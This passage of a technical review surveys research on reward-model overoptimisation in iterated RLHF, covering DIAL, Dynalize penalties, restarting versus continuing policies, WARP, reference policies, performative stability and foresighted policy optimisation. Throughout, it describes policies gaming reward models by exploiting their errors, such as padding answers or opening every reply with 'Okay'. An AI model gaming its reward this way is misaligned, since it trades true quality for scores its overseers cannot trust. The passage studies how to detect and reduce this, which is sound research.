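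Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL during PPO on 227 prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A larger language model judged whether each response complied or refused, and this judgement determined the true reward. After each of 20 epochs, the policy wrote one new response per prompt, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these responses. Over three seeds, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and was higher on held-out prompts. They show these results as curves, without numerical values.

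The main results for DIAL come from tasks with no policy training. In one, the reward model had labels for English text and only unlabelled text in Korean, Thai and Chinese. DIAL raised its average accuracy in those three languages from 62.1 to 66.1 per cent, about the same as training on labels in those languages. In another, DIAL used ten labelled comparisons and 130,000 unlabelled examples to raise accuracy on a safety dataset from 84.5 to 92.0 per cent.

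DIAL helped much less when the new text differed in substance. Reward models trained on short fragments of student essays had a rank correlation of 0.508 with human scores for whole essays. DIAL raised this to 0.556, while training on labelled whole essays gave 0.855. Translation mostly preserves what makes an answer good, but a whole essay has qualities that a fragment lacks. Overoptimisation is probably closer to the essay case, because PPO changes the features that the reward model misjudges.

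DIAL needs the original human labels but no labels for the new responses. Its adversarial training can be unstable, so Wu and Choudhury halved the learning rates every five epochs in the PPO experiment. The same schedule did not help the fixed-reward baseline.

### Penalties for exploited patterns

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores while the policy trains. Their method, Dynalize, uses two other language models. Every five training steps, a large model called the proposer examines 32 recent responses and their scores. It looks for a flaw shared by high-scoring responses and writes a description of it, which becomes a penalty. A smaller model, the judge, checks every response against the active penalties. The policy's reward is

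reward = R(prompt, response) − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered).

A response that scores 2.0 but triggers two penalties gets a reward of 1.0, less than an unpenalised response that scores 1.4. Each check can add at most one penalty, and Dynalize drops a penalty once the sampled responses no longer trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling and creative writing. The reward model for counselling came from psychologists' preferences, and the one for creative writing came from people's preferences between stories. The researchers used external benchmarks graded by a language model as the measure of true quality.

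| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1 to 6), reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing (0 to 100), reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. Penalties reduced the fall from 0.32 to 0.12 points in counselling and from 4.1 to 1.6 in creative writing. The best scores were also higher with penalties, so stopping the run without penalties at its peak would not have matched Dynalize.

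The exploited patterns were often easy to see. Without penalties, about 60 per cent of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The same model served as the proposer and the benchmark's grader, so it might have given higher scores to responses that followed its own rules. When two other language models regraded the counselling conversations, the gains were similar or larger. All three models could still share biases that people do not have, and the counselling comparison used only one run per method.

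Dynalize uses the proposer's judgement of what counts as a flaw instead of new human labels. Unlike OCRM, it can respond to patterns that never appeared in the old comparisons, but only once they are fairly common. The 32 responses come from 16 prompts, and the proposer must find a flaw under at least two of them. If a flaw occurs independently in 1 per cent of responses, a single check has about a 4 per cent chance of sampling enough examples, compared with 84 per cent if the flaw occurs in 10 per cent of responses.

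Baldo and colleagues also tested whether retraining the reward model on the discovered flaws would make the penalties unnecessary. They paired responses that triggered no penalty with responses to the same prompt that triggered at least one, and labelled the penalty-free responses as preferred. This added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000. A policy trained against the new reward model overoptimised it too. Most of the exploited patterns were new, although asking several questions at once was exploited both times. The reward model's accuracy on its test set hardly changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent, and did not reveal either set of exploits.

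This result is discouraging for retraining, but the labels were weaker than those in iterated RLHF. The preferred responses had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new data could carry over any error the proposer had missed. People comparing the same responses might have caught some of those errors.

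## Where each round's policy starts and what it is held close to

A better reward model helps only if the policy can still learn from it. The policy's starting parameters and the reference policy in the KL penalty both affect whether it can. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, restarting every round from the SFT policy was the safest choice, but it discards any useful policy training from earlier rounds.

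### Three starting points

If the policy restarts each round, earlier rounds influence it only through the reward model. Continuing starts the new round from the parameters the last round ended with. Interpolation (LITI) starts it only a fraction η of the way from the last round's starting parameters to its final ones.

Suppose one of the policy's parameters is 1.0 in the SFT policy and 3.0 at the end of round one. Round two starts at 1.0 if it restarts from the SFT policy and at 3.0 if it continues from round one. With an η of 0.3, the interpolated start is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 3.0 = 1.6. If round two moves the parameter from 1.6 to 2.6, round three starts at 0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 2.6 = 1.9.

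Applying the rule repeatedly gives

start of round k = SFT policy + η × (sum of the changes made in rounds 1 to k−1).

In the example, the two rounds changed the parameter by 2.0 and 1.0, and 30 per cent of that total is 0.9. With interpolation, the first round's contribution therefore doesn't shrink with each later round. If the policy learned to pad its answers in round one, 30 per cent of that change in the parameters remains at the start of round four, unless the rounds in between reversed it.

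### What happened over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues' baseline restarts the policy each round and uses all the data. No other starting policy beat it. Restarting was nearly as robust with the equal sample.

Starting each round from the previous round's policy gave the worst results. The policy overoptimised in rounds one and two and never recovered, with a mean gold score at or below zero in rounds three and four. Restarted runs that also used the equal sample improved in every round, so the choice of data cannot explain the failure.

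Under interpolation, the mean gold score rose each round but after four rounds was still below that of the restarted runs. Scores also varied widely between seeds, because the runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover under interpolation. A developer who trains only one policy might get one of those runs.

The restarted policies did better than the continued and interpolated ones at equal KL divergence, and also when Wolf and colleagues plotted the gold score against training steps. The second comparison matters because the first may be unfair to the continued and interpolated policies, which begin round four far from the SFT policy. They inherited part of that distance from earlier rounds, whereas a restarted policy covered all of it while training against the newest reward model.

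Interpolation improved a lot when the proxy reward models grew from 70 to 160 million parameters. Wolf and colleagues suggest that larger reward models guide a damaged policy back more accurately and cause less damage to begin with. They expect that interpolation might match or overtake restarting after more rounds, but they ran only four. They do not report their value of η. With η close to 1, interpolation is almost the same as continuing, so a smaller value might have improved some of the bad runs.

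### Why an overoptimised policy is hard to repair

Wolf and colleagues attribute the continued policies' failure to a loss of entropy. Entropy is the average of −log(probability) over a policy's own responses, and it is high when the responses are varied. Long optimisation against one reward model tends to reduce entropy because the policy concentrates on whatever scores best.

Suppose the policy has only two possible answers to the furniture question, a short one with probability p and a padded one with probability 1 − p. If one parameter controls the log-odds between them, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that parameter is

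p × (1 − p) × ( R(short) − R(padded) ).

At p = 0.5, the slope is a quarter of the difference in reward. If round one has reduced p to 0.001, the slope is about a thousandth of the difference. A retrained reward model may score the short answer much higher, but the policy would shift toward it about 250 times more slowly than at p = 0.5. In practice, PPO estimates the slope from samples, and 77 per cent of batches of 256 responses would contain no short answer.

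Low entropy also weakens the next reward model. Out of 1,000 pairs of responses sampled from this policy, about two would contain one short and one padded answer, compared with 500 at p = 0.5. Labellers would nearly always be comparing two padded answers.

Damage can also add up across rounds. In the earlier example, the true score returns to zero at a distance of 28. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated rounds, one round that covers a distance of 30 ends at −0.6, and four such rounds end at −2.4. If every round stopped at its peak instead, four rounds would reach 12.4.

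A policy that restarts each round keeps neither the gains nor the losses from earlier rounds. If the reward models never improved, it would score −0.6 after four rounds that were too long, and 3.1 after four rounds that stopped on time. Compared with continuing from the previous round's policy, restarting would score 1.8 points higher in the first case and 9.3 points lower in the second.

The AlpacaFarm runs were much closer to the first case. Their 6,000 PPO steps took the first-round policy well past its peak, so restarting discarded mostly damage. The experiment is therefore a hard test of continuing from the previous round's policy, and a different stopping rule might change the ranking. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart.

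A developer cannot see the gold score but could check whether a round has made the policy worse before starting the next one. Labellers could compare the new policy's answers with those of the policy it started from, and the developer could return to the earlier policy if the new one won less than half the time. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, so a serious decline would be easy to detect.

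### Where the interpolated start comes from

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, introduced interpolation as a starting point for later rounds of reinforcement learning. They adapted it from a method for fine-tuning on labelled examples and combined it with two other kinds of averaging. Each of their rounds has three stages:

1. Train two policies separately from the same start. The reference for each is a moving average of its own parameters, which usually shifts 1 per cent of the way towards the current policy after every step.
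2. Merge the two policies by spherical interpolation, which combines the directions in which they changed and keeps the size of the change. The changes were nearly perpendicular. An ordinary average of two perpendicular changes of length 1 has a length of only 0.71.
3. Move the merged policy back towards the start of the round, usually with an η of 0.3. The result is the start of the next round.

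The third stage works because scaling back the change to a policy reduces KL divergence proportionally more than reward. If the change is small, keeping 30 per cent of it keeps 30 per cent of the gain in reward but only 9 per cent of the divergence, which grows with the square of the change. Ramé and colleagues observed the same pattern in real changes, which are larger.

A Gemma model with about 7 billion parameters was trained for five rounds, and its answers were compared with those of other models. In the table, a "slightly better" answer scores 0.5, a "better" one 1 and a "much better" one 1.5. Worse answers get the corresponding negative scores.

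| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| One run with a moving-average reference | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

WARP's scores stopped rising after the third round. Ramé and colleagues used the same reward model throughout and collected no new preferences, so WARP does not test iterated RLHF. It does show that two or three rounds of policy training can improve a policy without retraining the reward model. Some of the gain from repeated rounds in other pipelines may also come from the repeated policy training.

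Wolf and colleagues used only the third stage. They trained one policy per round with a KL coefficient of 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for Ramé and colleagues, though the two reward models may have different scales, so the effective difference may not be exactly a thousandfold. Wolf and colleagues' policies therefore had much more freedom to overoptimise before the interpolation, which makes keeping part of the change from training less attractive.

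### The reference policy

Many pipelines change the starting policy and the reference together, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters.

| Method | Start of a later round | Reference for the KL penalty | KL coefficient | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues, restart | SFT policy | SFT policy | 0.0001 | Retrained on new labels |
| Wolf and colleagues, interpolated start | Average of the last round's start and end | Start of the current round | 0.0001 | Retrained on new labels |
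| Ackermann and colleagues, OCRM | Last policy | Last policy | 0.05 | Retrained on reweighted old labels |
| Ramé and colleagues, WARP | Average of the last round's start and merged end | Moving average of the current policy | 0.1 | Fixed |

In theory, the start should not matter at all if training runs for long enough. The policy that exactly maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

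π(response) = π_ref(response) × exp( R(response) / β ) / Z,

where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula contains the reference policy and the reward model but not the starting policy.

With the SFT policy as a permanent reference, the ideal policy of round k depends only on the newest reward function. If the reference is always the previous round's policy, the formula applies to its own output again and again, and the exponents add up:

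π_k(response) ∝ π_SFT(response) × exp( ( R₁(response) + … + R_k(response) ) / β ).

Because the sum of k scores is k times their mean, a moving reference has the same ideal policy as a mean ensemble of all k reward models with the SFT policy as the reference and a KL coefficient of β/k. Every earlier reward model still affects the policy, and the penalty for moving away from the SFT policy weakens each round.

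The earlier scores for the furniture question illustrate the difference. The reward models from three rounds gave the short answer 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2, totalling 6.0, and the padded answer 5.0, 1.0 and 0.6, totalling 6.6. With β = 1 and a moving reference, the odds of the padded answer over the short one are exp(0.6), or about 1.8, times what they were under the SFT policy. With a fixed reference, only the newest scores count, and the odds are exp(−1.6), or about 0.2, times the SFT odds. The last two reward models both prefer the short answer, but under the moving reference their combined preference is still smaller than the first model's mistaken preference for the padded one.

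A moving reference also reduces entropy when the reward model is right. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the SFT policy and the better one scores one point higher in every round. With β = 1 and a fixed reference, the ideal policy gives the better answer a probability of 0.73 in every round. With a moving reference, the probability is 0.73 after the first round and rises to 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98 over the next three.

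When β is tiny, PPO training ends long before the policy reaches the optimum. At β = 0.0001, a one-point advantage in reward would multiply a response's odds by exp(10,000) under the optimal policy. The result therefore depends on where the policy started and how long it trained, and the choice of reference hardly matters. This makes the AlpacaFarm comparison almost entirely a test of the starting policy.

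Ramé and colleagues ran the opposite test within a single round, keeping the starting policy and the reward model fixed and changing only the reference. With the SFT policy as the reference, the reward soon levelled off at about −0.62 for a β of 0.1, and at −0.46 for a β of 0.01. With a moving-average reference and a β of 0.1, the reward rose further, and the policy earned more reward at a given KL divergence. Without a penalty, the KL divergence reached 200 nats after about 1,000 of the planned 9,000 steps.

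These rewards come from the reward model that the policy trained against, so part of the gain could be overoptimisation. Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model available, so they had no larger one to use as a gold model. The OCRM ablation is better evidence on this point because moving the reference raised the win rate under a gold model, though it used only one seed.

### Why continuing worked in another experiment

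Ackermann and colleagues also continued from the last policy at every stage, and their policies, which started each new stage already performing well, kept improving. In their main summarisation experiment, ordinary PPO raised the win rate from the SFT policy's 17.8 per cent to 62.9 per cent, even without a corrected reward model. Continuing from a policy like that preserves progress, whereas Wolf and colleagues continued from policies whose true score had collapsed.

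The KL penalty is probably a large part of the reason. At a divergence of 50 nats, it subtracts 2.5 points from the reward with Ackermann and colleagues' coefficient and 0.005 with Wolf and colleagues'. The reward scales may differ, but hardly by a factor of 500. Ackermann and colleagues moved the reference at every stage, so their policies could still move far overall, but only in limited steps, with a new reward model after each.

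The number of training samples does not explain the difference. Each OCRM stage used 100,000 responses, about twice as many as a round of the AlpacaFarm experiment. Ackermann and colleagues found it best to train until the policy had roughly converged under the current reward model. A policy can converge at a moderate distance if the penalty is strong, but with a very weak penalty it would converge only after severe overoptimisation.

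The first reward model was probably much better too, because it was trained on far more comparisons than the 1,000 in the first AlpacaFarm round. Summarising a post is also a narrower task than following arbitrary instructions, so the reward model may have had fewer errors for the policy to exploit.

OCRM resets PPO's value function and optimiser whenever the reward model changes. This could matter for a continued policy. If the old value function predicts a reward of 3 and the new reward model gives typical answers −2, those answers score five points below the prediction, and PPO at first makes good and bad ones alike less probable. Wolf and colleagues do not say whether they reset either. In Ackermann and colleagues' ablation, resets alone changed the win rate by only 0.4 points, but the reward model stayed the same in that run, so the old value function was not out of date.

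Policy size is a weaker explanation. Ackermann and colleagues' policies had between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters and Wolf and colleagues' had 410 million, but Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. Rerunning the AlpacaFarm loop with several KL coefficients, starting each round from the previous round's policy, would show how much of the failure comes from the weak penalty.

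### Reward models that cannot train a fresh policy

Restarting the policy also carries a risk, because a reward model that developed alongside one policy may work well for that policy but fail to train a new one.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested learned reward models by freezing them and training new policies on them from random starting parameters. They call poor performance by a new policy a relearning failure. In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They collected 2,000 comparisons between short stretches of the robot's behaviour over 50 iterations, with labels simulated from the true reward. Between iterations, the policy trained against the current reward model. They varied the total amount of policy training, up to 8 million time steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same.

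More policy training improved the original policy but made the reward model worse at training fresh policies. McKinney and colleagues learned ten reward models for each setting and trained five fresh policies on each model, so the result does not come from a single run.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the preference data had become too one-sided. With 8 million steps, the original policy was soon running well, and nearly all the comparisons were between good stretches of behaviour. With 1 million steps, the comparisons covered bad, mediocre and good behaviour. A fresh policy starts out behaving badly, so it needs a reward model that gives higher scores to slightly less bad behaviour. This explanation fits the results, but they offer it as a hypothesis.

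The reward model in HalfCheetah was trained on every comparison collected so far. Keeping all the data therefore does not guarantee that failures won't be relearned if most of the data comes from policies that are already good.

Fresh policies failed in a different way on a smaller task, in which an agent on a grid earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original policy mostly stayed there, so the reward model had few examples from the outer room and sometimes gave high scores to places in it. Some fresh policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every fresh policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging made little difference to the original policy, so a developer who checked only that policy would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

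In another simple grid task, more policy training caused no significant relearning failures. McKinney and colleagues warn that their tasks are small and the remedies may not work on larger ones.

In iterated RLHF, the risk is greatest when a developer restarts from the SFT policy but trains the reward model only on the latest data. In the straight-line example, a reward model trained on answers of 250 to 350 words has a slope of minus two, so it favours shorter answers. This is correct for a policy that continues from 300 words, since the ideal length is 200. But a restarted policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words, and training it against the same reward model would make them even shorter.

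The AlpacaFarm runs with this combination did not fail in this way, and they scored only slightly lower than the runs with the equal sample. One reason may be that an SFT policy is a far better starting point than a robot with random parameters. Its answers are also much like those of later policies, so what the reward model learns from one set partly applies to the other.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, report a more encouraging retraining test. Their method starts from a reward function that a person has written by hand, and learns a correction to it:

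corrected reward = hand-written reward + correction.

In each iteration, a policy trains on the corrected reward, labellers compare its behaviour with a separate policy's, and the correction is fitted to all the preferences collected so far. When the hand-written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method is biased towards lowering the worse behaviour's reward and leaving the better one's unchanged. This is meant to remove the incentive for one exploit without creating incentives for others.

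Fresh policies trained on the repaired rewards reached near-optimal performance. This may be partly because one side of each comparison normally comes from the comparison policy, so the data do not narrow to the latest policy's behaviour. The hand-written reward also gives some guidance where there are no preferences.

The exception was glucose monitoring, a simulated task in which the policy manages a patient's blood sugar. Performance got worse when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained the fresh policy for substantially more steps than they had used while learning the reward. This is probably because labellers can penalise only the exploits that some policy has already found, and a policy trained for longer finds more. The same could happen to a developer who runs short rounds to collect preferences and then trains the final policy for much longer on the last reward model.

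One advantage of restarting from the SFT policy is that each round is also a mild test of whether the reward model can be used to retrain a policy. If the reward model works only for the policy that produced its data, the restarted policy will do badly, and labellers will see its answers in the next round. If training instead continues from the previous round's policy, the fault could go unnoticed for many rounds.

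### Iterated direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model, because it rearranges the formula for the ideal policy so that the policy itself supplies the score:

implied score = β × log( π(response) / π_ref(response) ).

DPO puts this score into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of R and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss. In the iterated version, the current policy generates new pairs of responses, labellers choose the better one in each pair, and DPO trains the policy again. Developers often use the latest policy as both the starting point and the reference for the next round.

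Moving the reference to the current policy resets all implied scores to zero. Suppose a preferred answer's implied score is 3 points above its rival's after one round. The predicted preference is then 0.95, and further training on that pair has a gradient of only 0.05. If the next round moves the reference, the lead returns to zero, the prediction is 0.5 and the gradient is ten times larger. DPO then pushes the two answers further apart as strongly as if it had never trained on them.

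With enough data on all responses, DPO has the same optimal policy as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so the sum over rounds applies to it too. When the reference policy changes between rounds, wrong preferences from round one keep affecting the policy until later rounds outweigh them, and the policy's entropy can fall even when all the labels are correct.

A fixed reference has the opposite weakness. If each round trains only on its newest pairs and runs to convergence, those pairs determine all the implied scores, and the policy loses what it learned in earlier rounds. A moving reference carries that knowledge forward. A developer who keeps the SFT policy as the reference should therefore probably train on the pairs from every round, for much the same reason that all the data helped the restarted policies in AlpacaFarm. A moving average of the policy is a compromise between a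 fixed and a moving reference, and Ramé and colleagues note that earlier work had used one as the reference for DPO.

In their summarisation experiments, Ackermann and colleagues found that DPO also did worse with longer training, and they report its results after 100,000 samples, compared with 300,000 for PPO. They trained DPO for only one round, so their results do not show whether a moving reference makes the decline worse. A direct test would run several rounds of DPO twice from the same SFT policy, with the same number of new labels per round, using the SFT policy as the reference throughout one run and the latest policy in the other. Labelling the pairs and scoring the outputs with a gold reward model would show whether the true score fell sooner when the reference moved.

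## When retraining fails to converge or reinforces errors

Each round of retraining fits the reward model to responses from the latest policy. Optimising against that reward model then produces a new policy with different responses, which change the next reward model. These changes may shrink until another round alters nothing, but they may also oscillate or carry an error from one round to the next.

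### Performative stability

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of models that influence their own data. In one example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from deploying it produces the same model.

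Wolf and colleagues apply this idea to iterated RLHF. The reward model takes the place of the bank's model, and its data are responses from a policy optimised against it. If the reward model is stable, a developer who optimises a policy against it, labels the policy's responses and retrains will get the same reward model back.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on the newest data converges to a unique stable model under three conditions:

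- **Sensitivity:** if the model's parameters move by some distance, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that distance.
- **Smoothness:** the gradient of the loss changes by at most B times any change in the parameters or the data.
- **Strong convexity:** the loss curves upwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least C.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εB/C. If that factor is below 1, the distance shrinks by at least a fixed fraction every round, which is called linear convergence.

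The straight-line reward model can show both convergence and its failure. An answer of L hundred words has quality 4L − L². Suppose the lengths of the SFT policy's answers are normally distributed, with an average of 100 words and a standard deviation of 25. For answers that average m hundred words, the best-fitting line has a slope of 4 − 2m. If the SFT policy is the reference, the ideal policy under a KL penalty has an average length of

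m = 1 + 0.0625 × slope / β,

where 0.0625 is the variance of the SFT policy's lengths. Substituting this into 4 − 2m gives

next slope = 2 − (0.125 / β) × current slope.

Each round therefore multiplies the slope's deviation from its stable value by −0.125/β. The deviation changes sign every round, and its size halves if β is 0.25 but grows by a quarter if β is 0.1. The table gives the policy's average length in words after each round.

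| Round | β = 0.25, latest data only | β = 0.1, latest data only | β = 0.1, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 225 | 225 |
| 2 | 125 | 69 | 147 |
| 3 | 138 | 264 | 153 |
| 4 | 131 | 20 | 155 |
| Stable length | 133 | 156 | 156 |

In the middle column, every reward model is accurate on the answers it was trained on. The first correctly scores longer answers higher, the policy then makes its answers too long, and the second correctly scores shorter ones higher. The swings in length grow until the answers cannot get any shorter.

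Training each new reward model on the data from every round so far stops the swings without changing β, because the model averages the slopes from all those rounds. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models retrained on generated text, where fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise the loop.

Most of the theory assumes weak feedback. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the original analysis does not cover cases where the equivalent of εB/C is far above 1. Later algorithms converge to a stable random mixture of models instead of a single model, but they have to deploy many models to get there. In RLHF, each deployment could require another round of labelling.

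### Why PPO can break the sensitivity condition

Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can lead PPO to a very different policy, so the sensitivity condition generally fails.

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the SFT policy and score 2.00 and 2.01, and retraining lowers the second score by 0.02. With a β of 0.25, the ideal policy's probability of giving the second answer falls from 0.51 to 0.49. With Wolf and colleagues' β of 0.0001, it falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the next reward model would train on almost entirely different responses because of a tiny change in one score.

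Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example of such a jump. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The true outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

A stronger KL penalty makes the policy less sensitive. In the straight-line example, retraining converges for any β above 0.125, but a β of 0.0001 would multiply the error by 1,250 each round. PPO would not reach the ideal policy in 6,000 steps, so training length probably limited the swings in the AlpacaFarm experiment more than the penalty did.

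Reward models also violate the strong convexity condition, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount. Perdomo and colleagues show that a quadratic penalty on the parameters can make a convex loss strongly convex, but a neural network's loss generally isn't convex.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits RLHF better because the reward model affects the policy only through its scores, but near-ties between scores could still make the policy change abruptly.

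A loop that breaks these conditions can still converge. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) says only that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any of the three fails.

Retraining can also converge to a poor result. Wolf and colleagues argue that a stable reward model would not be overoptimised, since it would still perform optimally on the responses of the policy trained against it. But "optimally" means only as well as that type of reward model can, which could still be poorly. Even a reward model that is perfectly accurate on those responses could be stable while the policy writes bad answers, if it wrongly scores the alternatives lower and is never trained on them.

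### The policy as leader

Gauthier and colleagues study the same loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader because its outputs determine the reward model's training data. The reward model follows by fitting those data.

Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. The policy's objective, J(θ, φ), is its average score minus the KL penalty. If φ*(θ) is the reward model that results from retraining on the policy's responses, a leader that takes retraining into account maximises J(θ, φ*(θ)). By the chain rule, its gradient is

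∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ).

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed and is the only term PPO uses. The second, the parameter-steering term, measures how a change in the policy would alter the next reward model, and how that would alter the policy's score.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving out the second term can cause what they call alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces those errors. Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing term to the policy's reward.

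The exact term requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the reward model's loss, which is impractical for a large model. The approximation considers one response and one training step. Let r be the response's current score and U its true utility, and suppose the reward model minimises the squared error

½ (r − U)².

The gradient of this loss with respect to φ is (r − U)∇r, where ∇r is the gradient of the score. A training step with learning rate η therefore changes the parameters by −η(r − U)∇r. To find the resulting change in the response's own score, take the dot product with ∇r:

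change in score ≈ −η (r − U) ‖∇r‖².

Without the constant η, the correction is −(r − U)‖∇r‖². The squared norm cannot be negative, so the sign depends only on whether the reward model overrates or underrates the response. If r is above U, retraining would lower the score, so FPO subtracts from the reward in advance, and it adds to the reward if r is below U. The correction is larger for responses whose scores are easier to change.

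In the first furniture example, the reward model gave the short answer 2.1 and the padded one 3.1, but their true values were 2 and 1. If the squared norm and the weight on the correction are both 1, the corrected rewards are 2 and 1. The policy now prefers the short answer only because the correction has replaced the reward model's scores with the true values, and a developer who knew those values could train on them directly.

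The oracle-free version of FPO estimates the error from the reward model's recent changes. If the last update lowered a response's score from 3.1 to 2.4, the score was probably too high, and the correction is −0.7. This version assumes that the reward model is still moving in the right direction and that its last update, made on other responses, is informative about this one.

The exact steering term is less clearly helpful than the approximation. It accounts for how training the reward model on one response changes the scores of all the policy's responses. A policy could therefore also gain by writing responses that raise the next reward model's scores in general. Gauthier and colleagues do not prove that the leader's best policy also has the highest true utility.

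### How accurate labels can reinforce an error

Retraining on an accurate label lowers an overrated answer's score, so it is not obvious how retraining could reinforce an error. One explanation, from Gauthier and colleagues, is that by the time the reward model penalises one fault, the policy is already producing responses that the reward model does not yet score accurately. Overoptimisation would then continue, with a new error each time.

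Their analysis of a linear reward model describes actual reinforcement. Suppose the reward model scores an answer as

w₁ × detail + w₂ × padding,

with weights of 0.2 and 0.1. The ideal answer has two units of detail and no padding, and true utility is 10 × exp(−0.3 × d²), where d is the distance from that ideal. A quadratic penalty stands in for the KL penalty, and with a strength of 0.2 the policy's best answer has one unit of detail and half a unit of padding.

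That answer has a true utility of 6.9, but its score is only 0.25. One training step on the correct label, with a learning rate of 0.01, raises the weights to about 0.27 and 0.13. The weight on padding has gone up by a third, even though the answer's utility would have been 7.4 without padding. The label was accurate for the answer as a whole, but without another answer for comparison, the reward model could not separate the effect of padding from that of the other feature.

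The policy responds with more detail and more padding in the same two-to-one ratio. The true utility rises to 7.9 and then falls. The process settles at 3.3 units of detail and 1.6 of padding, where the true utility is 2.7. The reward model also scores this answer at 2.7, so it is stable and exactly right about the only answer the policy writes.

Gauthier and colleagues prove a general version of this result under certain conditions, including a sufficiently small learning rate. The policy's best answer always points in the direction of the reward model's weights, and each training step changes the weights only along that direction. Training on exact labels can therefore scale the weights up or down but can't correct their relative sizes.

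The result depends on both the reward model and the data. A linear model cannot represent a utility that peaks and then falls. The policy also generates only one answer per update, so the data never contain two answers that differ only in padding. Sampling several different answers per update would let even a linear model learn that padding lowers quality near the current policy.

### Toy experiments on capacity and memory

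Gauthier and colleagues first simulated a linear reward model with 50 features, of which only three affected the true utility. The reward model received one answer per update for 300 updates. Under standard training, the policy used the irrelevant features more and more, and its true utility fell. With the correction, the policy came close to the optimum.

The second simulation used a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and the true utility peaked at one point. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy took 15 training steps against the reward model, which then trained on a buffer of the 50 most recent samples, five of them new. Standard training raised the true utility at first but never reached the peak. FPO came close to the peak. The results were similar over five random seeds.

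In both simulations, the correction used the true utility directly, whereas standard training used it only to label the reward model's data. The simulations therefore show that the correction works when the true utility is available, but not that a developer could make it work without the true utility.

Gauthier and colleagues also varied the size of the neural network and its sample buffer under standard training, again with five seeds. Hidden layers of 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Increasing the buffer from 1 to 500 samples did not consistently help, but keeping every sample let even the small network's policy approach the peak. Either a stronger reward model or a complete training history could therefore make FPO unnecessary in this setting.

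The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that retraining has a single best result. Gauthier and colleagues tested this assumption at 81 points during one simulation, and it was false at all of them. They also compared the policy gradient from their approximate correction with the gradient from the version that uses second derivatives, and the two pointed in nearly the same direction (average cosine similarity was 0.956, where 1 means identical directions). The approximation therefore still works in this small network, although the theorem behind it does not strictly apply.

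### The Llama experiment

The language-model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using best-of-8 selection instead of PPO. For each of 500 prompts, the policy generated eight responses of at most 32 tokens. Standard training picked the response with the highest reward model score, and FPO picked the one with the highest corrected score. The policy then learned to imitate the chosen response.

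The reward model was DeBERTa-v3-base, a smaller language model. Only its final layer was trained, so it could reweight its existing features but not learn new ones. After each selection, it trained on a comparison between the chosen response and one from a frozen copy of the original Llama model.

The same frozen copy supplied the "true" preferences. It rated a response by the average probability it assigned to each token, so the true utility measured how typical the response was of the original model, which is a weak stand-in for human judgement. The oracle-aware correction therefore pulled the policy back towards its starting point, much as a KL penalty would, whereas standard selection included no such penalty.

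The trained models then answered the 817 prompts of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers without labels showing which model had written each one.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-aware FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
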